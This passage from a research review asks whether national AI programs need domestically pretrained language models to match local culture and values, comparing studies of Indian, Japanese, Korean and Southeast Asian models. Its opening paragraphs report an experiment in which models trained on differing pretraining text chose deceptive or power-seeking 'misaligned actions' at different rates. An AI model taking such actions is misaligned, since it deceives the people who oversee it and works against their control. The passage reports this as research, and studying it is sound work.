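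Tice and colleagues then trained all four models with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of answers. The difference between the models persisted after this training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text.

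The effect of the bad examples did not last through post-training, after which the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen more of an undesirable behavior may be easier to train out of it. Unwanted material in a foreign corpus therefore doesn't necessarily have a lasting effect on the assistant.

For the question of culture, the experiment's main weakness is that its post-training didn't target the behavior being tested. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. The result shows that general post-training can leave a pretrained disposition in place, but not that targeted post-training would fail. Bhatia and colleagues substantially changed a model's responses on immigration with preference pairs written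 for that purpose.

The added text was also unusually well targeted, with about 2,800 matching documents of each kind for each covered question. A national archive is unlikely to cover a tester's questions so thoroughly. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost. Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

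### Adding the text late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples at the end. They trained the finished base model, which had seen only unchanged text, on another billion tokens, half of them from the new documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout pretraining and had trained on about ten times as much of the added text.

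This late addition is continued pretraining, so the best controlled evidence that pretraining text shapes behavior is also evidence that a country can use this effect without training a model from scratch. Late text can also do harm. Bad examples added near the end of training increased misaligned choices even after post-training, while the same kind of text spread across all of pretraining left no such lasting increase.

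In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a less visible effect of text seen late in pretraining. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model, which had 1 billion parameters and had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each copy trained on 500 million more tokens from a single kind of source, such as general web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference optimization, which did not target safety.

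After SFT, the copies were almost indistinguishable in how often they refused harmful requests, how well they followed instructions and how they scored on ability tests. During preference optimization, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text. Reinforcement learning on an unrelated arithmetic task also reduced refusals more in the web-page copy, by 16.9 points compared with 6.1. A regional developer who compares two base models only after SFT could miss such a difference.

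The order of the text mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety and web text, but in different orders. On one test, refusal later fell by 50.7 points in the copy that got the safety text first and by 34.8 points in the copy that got it last.

The advantage shrank as the late text became a smaller share of what the model had seen:

- At 49 billion tokens of earlier training, the 500 million tokens were about 1% of the total, and the safety copy kept 9.1 points more of its refusals than the web copy.
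- At 504 billion tokens, they were about 0.1%, and the advantage was 3.0 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs.
- At 4 trillion tokens, they were about 0.01%, and the advantage was half a point.

A country would need 40 billion tokens of local text to make up 1% of a 4-trillion-token training set, which is probably more than many languages can supply. But Tice and colleagues got a large effect by adding 500 million new tokens, about 0.1%, after the first 550 billion. A likely reason is that their documents described the behavior being tested, whereas Lu and colleagues measured how well a separately taught behavior held up. If so, a small amount of text written to describe the desired behavior may change a foreign model, while a general collection of local text would have to be much larger.

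The findings on refusals may not extend to values. One of the six copies was trained on text about norms, including value surveys and guidance on how AI models should behave, but its refusals did not survive consistently better than the web copy's. Lu and colleagues also tested the models' expressed values and their tendency to agree with users, and found no stable differences. They conclude that late text affected how well refusals survived but did not shift the models' values more broadly.

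### When specialist text belongs in pretraining

The case for early exposure is stronger for knowledge. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) asked whether an organization with a small specialist collection should save it for fine-tuning or also mix it into pretraining. They used three collections of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which between zero and 5% was specialist text, then fine-tuned each model on the specialist collection until it stopped improving.

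Early mixing reduced the error in predicting unseen specialist text in all three fields, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. A model without early exposure needed up to 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same error. Accuracy rose by up to six percentage points on a mathematics test and four on a music theory test. On proofs, the model with 1 billion parameters did better than one with 3 billion that was trained on the specialist text only during fine-tuning.

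Baek and colleagues attribute the gain to less memorization. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on the small collection, and after about five passes it starts to memorize individual documents at the expense of learning the field. During pretraining, the surrounding general text limits this, so the model can go through the same collection more than 30 times.

An experiment on translation comes closer to the situation of a country whose language is rare online. Baek and colleagues trained small models to translate from English into Japanese and varied how much ordinary Japanese text the pretraining mix contained. Including translated sentence pairs in pretraining helped more when ordinary Japanese text was scarce. The benefit rose from about 2% to 5% when that text's share of the mix fell from 10% to 0.1%.

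That supports domestic pretraining for cultures that the web covers thinly, but those cultures may also have too little text to benefit. When a music collection had only 3 million or 30 million tokens, mixing it into a long pretraining run repeated it so often that the benefit shrank and could turn into a loss. Adding the music only during the last tenth of pretraining worked better for the 30-million-token collection, but still repeated the 3-million-token collection too often.

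The comparison also doesn't cover the choice most governments face, which is between their own model and one such as Qwen or Llama, trained on far more text. All the models in the comparison came from one team, DatologyAI, and trained on the same general text, so it tested only when to introduce the specialist text. In one of the three fields, early exposure made up for a threefold difference in model size, but in chemistry it closed only 23% of the gap. It might not make up for the much larger gap between a modest national model and a leading foreign one. Baek and colleagues say the right choice depends on how much specialist text is available, how far it is from ordinary web text and how heavily people will use the model.

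### Tracing cultural answers to documents

Researchers can also trace a model's answers back to the text it learned from, if the developer has published the corpus. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for OLMo-7B, an open American model, and its corpus, Dolma, in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing.

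For each dish or garment in the completions, they searched Dolma for documents that mentioned it near the culture's name and weren't mainly about other cultures. They then calculated what share these were of all the documents mentioning the item. If the share was exceptionally high compared with the shares for other cultures, they counted the association as memorized.

By this measure, the model had memorized 46% of the food items and 26% of the clothing items. Many of the others were items like chicken or t-shirts, which it produced for more than half of all cultures because the words are so common. It also attributed some cultures' items to others, such as kimonos to Koreans. Cultures that appear often in Dolma had more memorized items, and some rarely mentioned cultures had none.

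This is good evidence that gaps in a corpus lead to vague or borrowed answers about a culture. The evidence is still correlational, because Li and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more documents about the neglected cultures. It also concerns a model's knowledge of what people eat and wear, which is weak evidence of what the model will advise people to do.

### Why more Arabic text may not be enough

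Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that frequency is only part of the explanation. Even a large Arabic corpus may therefore not solve the problem for Arabic speakers. Naous and Xu collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, each in both Arabic and English, then placed the names in sentences and asked models to pick them out.

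In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B picked out 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it picked out 99.9% and 98.6%. Since the model recognized nearly all the Arab places in English, missing facts can't account for most of the gap in Arabic.

Part of the models' difficulty with Arab names comes from the Arabic language, in which many of these names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic. Models did best on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in a large web corpus. They did worse on Arab names that appeared more than a million times, because many of those were also common words, and their other meanings made up much of the count. Models had similar trouble with names that are also words in Persian, Urdu and other languages written in Arabic script.

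The way a model divides text into tokens can make this worse. A very common word usually gets its own token, so the model receives the same token whether the word names a village or serves as an adjective. This problem was most apparent in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Domestic pretraining lets a country design its own vocabulary, but a larger Arabic vocabulary isn't necessarily better. Developers who adapt a foreign model can also change its vocabulary, as AceGPT's developers did for one version.

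Much text in a local language may also be about other places. An earlier study by Naous and others (2024) found that models working in Arabic handled Western names and foods better than Arab ones. The researchers took most of their place names written in Arabic from Wikidata, a public database, and their final list had 11,436 Western locations and only 1,061 Arab ones. A database is not a training corpus, but Arabic web pages probably have a milder form of the same imbalance, since they include translated manuals, reports on European football and articles about American films.

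A developer who selects text only by language will therefore get an Arabic corpus that may not be about Arab life. To get text about Arab life, the developer would also have to select by subject and origin, which leaves less text to train on.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a domestic corpus with a foreign one. That would require training matched models from scratch, one on each corpus, and then giving both the same post-training. There may be no published study that does this.

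Some older studies come close to this kind of experiment. In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, Milios and BehnamGhader (2022) compared religious and ethnic bias in models trained separately on English, Greek and Persian. They concluded that the methods for detecting bias depend heavily on the language, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the corpora or the tests. The models also predate modern assistants and had no post-training in common. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) traced how cultural values shifted when small multilingual models were trained further on as few as 2,000 sentences from a source, but it started with models that were already pretrained.

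Another early study, *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022), tested mBERT and XLM, which share an architecture and were both trained on Wikipedia. Their scores on values were only weakly related. Minor differences in training can therefore change a model's apparent values, so comparing two models would not be enough. An experimenter would have to train several models on each corpus to be sure that the corpus caused a difference in values.

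A useful version of the experiment would include at least three groups of models of the same size:

- models pretrained on a domestic corpus
- models pretrained on a general foreign corpus
- models pretrained on the foreign corpus and then trained further on the domestic one

Each group would receive two kinds of post-training, one general and one built from local example answers and judgments. The researchers would test knowledge and values separately, in more than one language. They would also need to separate the effects of language from those of content, perhaps by translating part of each corpus.

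The cost would be modest by the standards of national AI programs. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $40,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining three groups of three models would therefore cost about $360,000, not including post-training and corpus preparation.

The most important comparison is between the first and third groups after local post-training. If the domestically pretrained models still fit local values much better, that would be strong evidence for training from scratch. If the two groups scored about the same, a country could start from a foreign model and spend the savings on local text and example answers.

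## Tests of regional models against the models they were built on

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from existing regional models. Most began as foreign models, so researchers can ask a regional model and the model it was built on the same questions and see what the local training changed. These comparisons test adaptation more than domestic pretraining, but they show what countries' efforts have achieved so far.

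### Six models made for India

Agarwal and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing six models made for Indian users and six global ones on CulturalBench, NormAd, the Inglehart–Welzel map and GlobalOpinionQA. The global models included GPT-4o and the three foreign models on which at least four of the Indian models were built.

| Indian model | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
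| Sarvam-M | 24 billion | Mistral 3.1 (France) |
| Aryabhatta | 8 billion | Google's Gemma (US) |
| Airavata | 7 billion | Meta's Llama 2 (US) |
| Gajendra | 7 billion | Meta's Llama 2 (US) |
| Nanda | 10 billion | Meta's Llama 3 (US), judging by its full name |
| Krutrim-2 | 12 billion | Apparently none |

Krutrim-2 is the only model in the study that may have been pretrained domestically, and Agarwal and colleagues say only that it "seems" to be trained from scratch. Nanda was built on Llama 3, but they tested Llama 3.1 instead, so the study has no direct before-and-after comparison for Nanda.

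In the other four cases, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Indian team's work. Indian teams often start from a foreign base model, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the results with the foreign developer's finished assistant. The difference between Airavata and Llama 2 therefore reflects Meta's post-training as well as the Indian team's work. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair for knowledge, since post-training teaches a model to follow instructions without adding facts. It is less fair for values, which post-training does change. Post-training could also affect the knowledge scores, because an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong.

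### Indian facts and customs

The table shows each pair's accuracy on the Indian questions, with the foreign model's score first. Guessing would score 25% on CulturalBench and 33% on NormAd.

| Starting model → Indian model | CulturalBench | NormAd, country only | NormAd, rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% | 78% → 64% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% | 64% → 42% |
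| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% | 39% → 41% |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% | 39% → 39% |

On CulturalBench, only Aryabhatta improved on its starting model, and it lost eight points on American questions. Sarvam-M fell from 0.81 to 0.79, a difference of only about one of the 46 Indian questions. The study reports this fall as statistically significant, which is possible only if repetitions of the same question count as separate evidence. A fairer reading is that Sarvam-M did about as well as Mistral, and that its Indian training added nothing this test could detect.

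All twelve models scored higher on American questions than on Indian ones. GPT-4o, for example, got 98% of the American questions right and 85% of the Indian ones. Some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty, because nothing ensures that the 20 American questions are as hard as the Indian ones. Comparing a regional model with the model it was built on avoids this problem, since both answer the same questions.

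Sarvam-M did much worse than Mistral on NormAd. In one scenario, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral correctly labeled this unacceptable, while Sarvam-M labeled it acceptable. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M's accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than Mistral's, a difference of seven or eight of the 29 questions about India.

Missing facts can't explain the whole drop, because Sarvam-M was still 14 points behind when the prompt stated the local rule. It also lost 11 points on American scenarios in that condition. Something in its training probably made it worse at applying a rule to a scenario, whichever country the rule came from. Training on more Indian text would not necessarily fix that.

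### How much local text the developers added

Results from Japan are more favourable to local training. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki et al., 2024) compared 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models on 19 tests in Japanese and English. Some of the Japanese developers had continued pretraining an English model on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese text. Others had pretrained from scratch on mainly Japanese text, with 130 billion to about a trillion Japanese tokens. The study tested only base models, so differences in post-training did not affect the results.

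Principal component analysis identified groups of tests on which the same models did well. The first component, general ability, accounted for 65% of the variation and rose with the amount of computing used to train on English text (a correlation of 0.92). On mathematics, programming and academic subjects, models' English and Japanese scores were strongly correlated (0.91 to 0.98). Developers therefore don't need Japanese text to make a model good at arithmetic in Japanese.

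The second component accounts for 15% of the variation and covers questions about Japan and translation from English into Japanese. It correlates strongly with the amount of computing used on Japanese text (0.78) and only weakly with the amount used on English (0.16). On one quiz about Japan, the models scoring highest and lowest on this component were about 40 percentage points apart.

The pattern held when Saito and colleagues looked only at the 20 models trained from scratch. Adapted models also did well on questions about Japan, which suggests that a model's knowledge of the country depends mostly on how much Japanese text it was trained on and less on whether that text came first. However, the study doesn't compare the two approaches at equal cost. The questions about Japan come from Japanese Wikipedia and cover subjects such as history, geography and famous people, so they barely test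 knowledge of etiquette. Saito and colleagues left out tests of safety and bias, and no test measured values.

A newer result from Southeast Asia also favours adaptation. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. The developers continued pretraining them on regional languages, reasoning problems, code and translations. In post-training, a stronger model graded their answers token by token.

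On SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages, the smaller model scored 51.57, compared with 46.06 for its Nvidia counterpart. The larger one scored 63.44, compared with 49.30, and also did better on the cultural tests. AI Singapore ran the evaluation itself. The overall score combines culture with reasoning, language understanding and following instructions, so it is better evidence that the regional models are more useful in general than that they fit local cultures.

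The larger SEA-LION model gained more than the smaller one, even though its continued pretraining used only 33.5 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion for the smaller model. The amount of text therefore can't fully explain the gains, and the larger model's capacity or the post-training may have mattered more. AI Singapore also found that more training text in Khmer, Lao and Tamil may bring smaller returns, because the developers kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which splits those languages into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did.

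### Exams in Thailand, Norway and Korea

Other adapted models have shown no measurable gain. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly from citizenship tests and from school and civil service exams. Two of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 trained further on local text. Typhoon, from the Thai company SCBX, scored 45.8% on the Thai questions, compared with 47.1% for Llama 3. Nordic-Llama3, from AI Sweden, scored 61.4% on the Norwegian questions, about one question fewer than Llama 3's 62.4%.

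Nordic-Llama3 also scored lower than Llama 3 in languages its developers were not targeting. On the Korean questions, it scored 22.8%, compared with Llama 3's 37.9%. Because a Swedish organisation developed the model, the Norwegian exam may understate what it learned about Sweden.

These results conflict with the Japanese ones less than they seem to. The question sets include some mathematics and science, subjects in which Saito and colleagues found that local text made little difference. The tested models also had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and training a small model on new material may erase some of its earlier knowledge.

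Models from Korean companies, trained primarily on Korean text, did better on the Korean questions. EXAONE 3, with 7.8 billion parameters, scored 44.8%, the highest of the six small models. Naver's HyperCLOVA X scored 71.7%, about 15 points ahead of the large French and Chinese models, but the American model GPT-4o scored 87.6%.

Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers rate the models' open-ended answers from 1 to 5. In one question, someone planning a business trip to Thailand wanted to know which parts of the body Thais consider sacred or unclean. Typhoon scored higher than Llama 3 for fluency in Thai (3.0 compared with 1.0) but slightly lower for cultural fit (3.0 compared with 3.5). In this case, local training improved the model's Thai but not the cultural fit of its answers.

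On a second task, the models continued a passage from a well-known national novel. HyperCLOVA X scored 4.7 for cultural fit in Korean and GPT-4o scored 4.3, although GPT-4o had scored higher on the questions. With 15 raters spread over six languages, differences this small are only suggestive.

The evidence therefore supports teaching a model about a country by adding a large amount of text about it, which continued pretraining can do. Fine-tuning on example answers in the local language is a poor substitute. Spliethöver and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 to 200,000 conversations from a Dutch counterpart of an English collection, then tested whether the models could tell which stereotypes Dutch people recognise. Performance did not rise steadily with the number of conversations. The conversations were not about stereotypes, and text in Dutch isn't necessarily about Dutch life.

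### Indian opinion

Under default prompting, all the Indian models were farther from India on the cultural map than the average American is. Aryabhatta was about as traditional as India but close to Western countries on self-expression. Gajendra matched India on self-expression but not on tradition. Sarvam-M came nearest overall, and under some other prompts it was closer to India than the United States is. Mistral, the French model it was built on, was closer still, so Sarvam-M's position probably comes from Mistral rather than from its Indian training.

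The results on public opinion are harder to interpret. No model leaned significantly toward India under default prompting. Sarvam-M's normalized tilt was 22% toward the United States, a stronger lean than Mistral's. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned significantly toward American opinion. The other three Indian models were close to neutral, which Agarwal and colleagues count as a failure for a model that claims to represent Indians.

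The similarity scores behind the tilt, on which 1 is a perfect match, show something that the tilt hides.

| Starting model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

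All four adapted models were closer to Indian opinion than their starting models were. Sarvam-M tilts more toward the United States only because its similarity to Americans rose slightly more than its similarity to Indians. The Indian and American publics have an average similarity of 0.48 on these questions, so Aryabhatta, Airavata, Gajendra and Nanda (0.54) were all more similar to Indians than Americans are. The claim that an American is a better stand-in for Indians than any Indian model is therefore false for these questions, although it holds on the map.

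This is weaker support for regional training than it appears, because a model can raise its similarity to every group by spreading its probability more evenly across the answers. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Some 53% of Indians called it somewhat or very good, 28% called it bad and the rest gave no answer. Among Americans, 82% called it bad. A model that gave all five options the same probability would have a similarity of about 0.86 to Indians and 0.54 to Americans on this question, even if it had no information about either group.

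Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra may have gained in roughly this way. All three scored only a little above chance on the Indian NormAd questions that named just the country, and they are also the three models whose answers were most similar to Indian opinion. Sarvam-M concentrated its probability more heavily on single answers. On military rule, it gave a probability of 98% to "very bad", which 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans chose.

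### Newer models in East and Southeast Asia

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (October 2026), Yao, Hwang and colleagues extended the question to newer models and other countries. They collected questionnaires and written judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They then had models answer as members of each community and measured how far the simulated answers were from those of the whole human sample. The regional models included LLM-jp-4 and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE 4.5 and A.X from South Korea, and SEA-LION v4.5.

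Telling a model whom to represent improved the match, for regional models as well as others. But Yao and colleagues still found a substantial gap when they compared the simulations with small random groups of real participants. The gap matters for domestic pretraining because the regional models include some trained from scratch and some adapted from English models. Saito and colleagues list earlier LLM-jp models in the first group and earlier Swallow models in the second.

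The simulated people also disagreed with one another less than real people did, as in Ziaei's study. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

Yao and colleagues asked participants what they personally valued and what they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures, the models matched the perceived expectations more closely than the personal values. Training on a national corpus could have the same effect, since people write a good deal about what their culture is supposed to value, and a model may learn that better than what its members personally value.

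The study's results are also a reason not to rely too heavily on questionnaires when judging regional models. Yao and colleagues used each person's answers to a standard values questionnaire to predict which values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regional model could match a national survey and still misjudge what people would want it to say about a particular family quarrel.

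None of these studies shows that a regional model matches its own public's values well, and the clearest gains may come partly from vaguer answers. This is consistent with the small improvements Jian and colleagues found after continued pretraining in six languages.

### Writing with an Indian model

Agarwal and colleagues also tested the models in ordinary use by asking 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, plus an email requesting leave from their boss. Twenty-four wrote without help. The others received suggestions as they typed, 36 from GPT-4o, 29 from Sarvam-M, and 26 from Sarvam-M with an added instruction that the user was Indian.

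The researchers then converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the assisted texts resembled the unassisted ones. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the added instruction. The difference between GPT-4o and Sarvam-M is statistically significant but small, and the difference between Sarvam-M with and without the instruction could be chance.

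For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, who is Pakistani. Sarvam-M did better on festivals, where it typically suggested Diwali and GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

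The added instruction made all the first suggestions Indian, so Sarvam-M could already produce suitable examples but did not do so by default. The descriptions stayed generic, with "spices that tell a story" and festivals full of lights and laughter, which an Indian reader might recognise as the language of a tourist brochure.

The study is the best evidence that the benchmark results carry over to a task people use these models for. However, no group wrote with Mistral, so the study can't show what Sarvam-M's Indian training changed, including whether it made the model less likely to suggest pizza.

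### Whether pretraining is to blame

Agarwal and colleagues think the main problem is a shortage of Indian cultural material, especially in pretraining. They think a little local fine-tuning can't outweigh a corpus that came mostly from Western internet users, and that a truly sovereign model would need large amounts of text written by Indians. This is the third step of the case for domestic pretraining. It may be right, but their experiment can't test it because all the adapted models started from foreign pretrained models.

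The Indian models' post-training could explain the same results. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages, and used little original Hindi text. Bhatia and colleagues found that models pick up positions from the example answers used in fine-tuning, whether or not anyone intended it. An answer that reflects American views about marriage still reflects them after translation into Hindi. A team that kept Mistral or Llama as the base model and paid Indians to write the examples might do much better, but none of these six models shows whether it would.

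Krutrim-2 is the study's closest test of the explanation. If it was trained from scratch, domestic control over pretraining was not enough to produce Indian values, since its similarity to Indian opinion was only 0.35, compared with 0.46 to American opinion. It answered 73% of the Indian CulturalBench questions correctly, the same as the smaller Llama 3.1. But a company can pretrain from scratch on much the same web pages as other companies, so Krutrim-2's results don't show what a mostly Indian corpus would do. Sarvam has since trained larger models from scratch, and testing those on the same questions would be more informative than testing another adaptation of Llama.

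## Fine-tuning on local survey, narrative and preference data

Several of the Indian teams trained their models on translated general-purpose instructions, so their results don't show what happens when a team chooses its data to teach local values. Other researchers have tried this on existing models, using small datasets of three kinds. Each kind teaches something different about, say, what grown children owe their parents:

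- **Survey answers** give a position. The model learns that a 60-year-old woman in Amman would probably tick "agree strongly", but not why.
- **Narratives and norms** describe a situation and how local people judge it, such as a son who turns down a job abroad because his mother is ill. The model may learn which considerations count, and when.
- **Preference pairs** marked by local people can teach judgment about advice, and also manner, such as how bluntly to disagree with a parent.

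Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce training costs. LoRA keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to some of its matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has 16 columns, LoRA trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. A developer can keep a separate addition, called an adapter, for each country.

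### Training on survey answers

An early example is CultureLLM, which Li, Chen and colleagues published in 2024. They took questions from the World Values Survey, generated variations on them and trained one adapter per culture. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that the adapted models got better at tasks such as detecting offensive language.

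Czolgowski and Iyasele then tested whether training a model on answers to some survey questions helps it predict answers to others. They asked three models how important God is, from 1 to 10, to each of 63 groups of people in the United States, China and Slovakia, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The five groups whose answers the Polish model Bielik-11B predicted worst were all American. The researchers trained Bielik-11B on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions about subjects other than religion. Training on the resulting 1,180 examples took under 14 minutes on one chip.

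The distance the model's answers would have to move to match the real ones fell for all five groups, from an average of about 3.1 points to 2.6. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the model had learned general patterns in how these Americans answer surveys.

A simpler explanation is that Bielik learned to give higher numbers. Before training, it answered 5 about 90% of the time for one American group in which 37% of real people answer 10, so almost any upward shift would have improved the match. The match also improved for 20 of the 23 groups from Slovakia, which is nearly as religious as the United States on this question, and worsened for 20 of the 23 groups from China, which is much less religious. Among the 12 American groups left out of training, the match improved for six and worsened for six.

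Results for Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, support the same conclusion. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained it on 1,003 answers from the five Chinese groups it matched worst. The match then got worse for four of those groups and better for 15 of the 17 American ones. The model's answers seem to have moved upward again, although Chinese respondents average only 2.8 on this question. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small or that its earlier post-training made it hard to change, but they tested neither idea.

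A government tuning a model for domestic use might tolerate errors about elderly people in China, but it would object if the model had only learned to give high answers and had learned nothing about the government's own citizens. To distinguish the two problems, researchers would need to test many questions, including some where the correct change is up and some where it is down.

### Higher scores and fewer opinions

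Survey tuning can also raise a model's score while making its answers more uniform. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the survey answers of 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models then predicted the answers of 80 other people per country. On questions with an ordered scale, a prediction earned partial credit for being close:

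score = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a question with four options, an answer one step away from the correct one still gets two-thirds of the credit. Fine-tuning raised every model's average score by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang used the same formula to compare simulated people from different countries with each other, where a higher score meant more varied answers. Real people scored 37.9 and the untuned models between 17.5 and 31.2. After tuning, no model scored above 11. The tuned models used 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question on average, compared with 3.6 for real people.

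Some of these uniform answers weren't the most popular ones. When asked about people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents said they trust them somewhat, but nearly all the tuned models gave the answer "do not trust very much" every time. That answer is rarely far from a person's actual answer, so it gets partial credit for most people even though it misstates the majority view. One tuned model's usual answer about attendance at religious services matched only 6% of people. A model trained this way can therefore produce stereotypes, including false ones, about the people it is supposed to represent.

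A country tuning a model for itself has more reason to care about disagreement among its own people than about differences between countries. But when Ziaei fine-tuned a model on survey data, disagreement within countries also shrank in the model's answers, most of all for Nigeria. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, and preference training might preserve more variety.

### Adding stories and norms

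Survey answers don't specify how a model should act in a particular situation. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more descriptive data would help. They trained adapters for ten cultures on survey answers, Wikipedia articles about each culture and the etiquette stories in NormAd, separately and in combination. They then tested how well the adapters detected offensive texts, using 68,607 human-labelled examples in the local languages.

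If an adapter has learned something specific to Korea, it should do better on Korean texts than the adapters for Greece or Brazil. For each culture's texts, Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore divided the matching adapter's score by the best score among the ten adapters, then averaged the results. This average, the distinctiveness score, is 1 when every culture's own adapter does best.

| Model | Survey only | Survey + Wikipedia | Survey + NormAd | All three |
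|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The etiquette stories made all three models more distinctive, while the Wikipedia articles helped only Llama, and only slightly. Adilazuarda and colleagues think the stories work better because they tie a norm to a situation. Combining all three sources did no better than using the survey alone.

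Adding the stories to the survey data helped less with the task itself. It raised Llama's accuracy measure from 29.6 to 40.9 out of 100, but barely changed Gemma's (39.2 to 40.0) or Qwen's (48.1 to 47.7). Part of the benefit of tuning may also come from learning to answer in the right format. Before fine-tuning, 21.2% of Llama's answers were unusable, and training on survey data alone cut that to 10.8%. Training on the NormAd stories alone had the opposite effect. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 45.4 to 19.6, probably because it had become worse at following instructions.

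The offensive texts are also an imperfect test of culture because they come from 59 datasets, whose makers may have applied different rules about what counts as offensive.

Developers who lack written stories can generate them. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had models role-play social situations, then trained models on the resulting conversations. This improved several models' alignment with cultural values. But a model can only role-play what it already associates with a culture, including clichés.

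### Why preference pairs must differ in values

Preference data has a different problem. As Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggested, people's choices can't teach a model a value on which both answers agree. Collecting more pairs of that kind doesn't help. Suppose that people judge an answer by its clarity, c, and by how religious it is, t, and that w is the weight they give to religion. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is then:

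σ(c(A) − c(B) + w × [t(A) − t(B)])

If both answers in a pair are equally religious, the last term is zero for any w, so training on such pairs would teach a model nothing about religion, even if devout annotators labeled a million of them.

Such pairs are common because a model usually writes both answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to differ in values. In the paper's illustration, a grieving user could get an answer that draws on faith or one about giving grief time. Preferences varied widely within each country.

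The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

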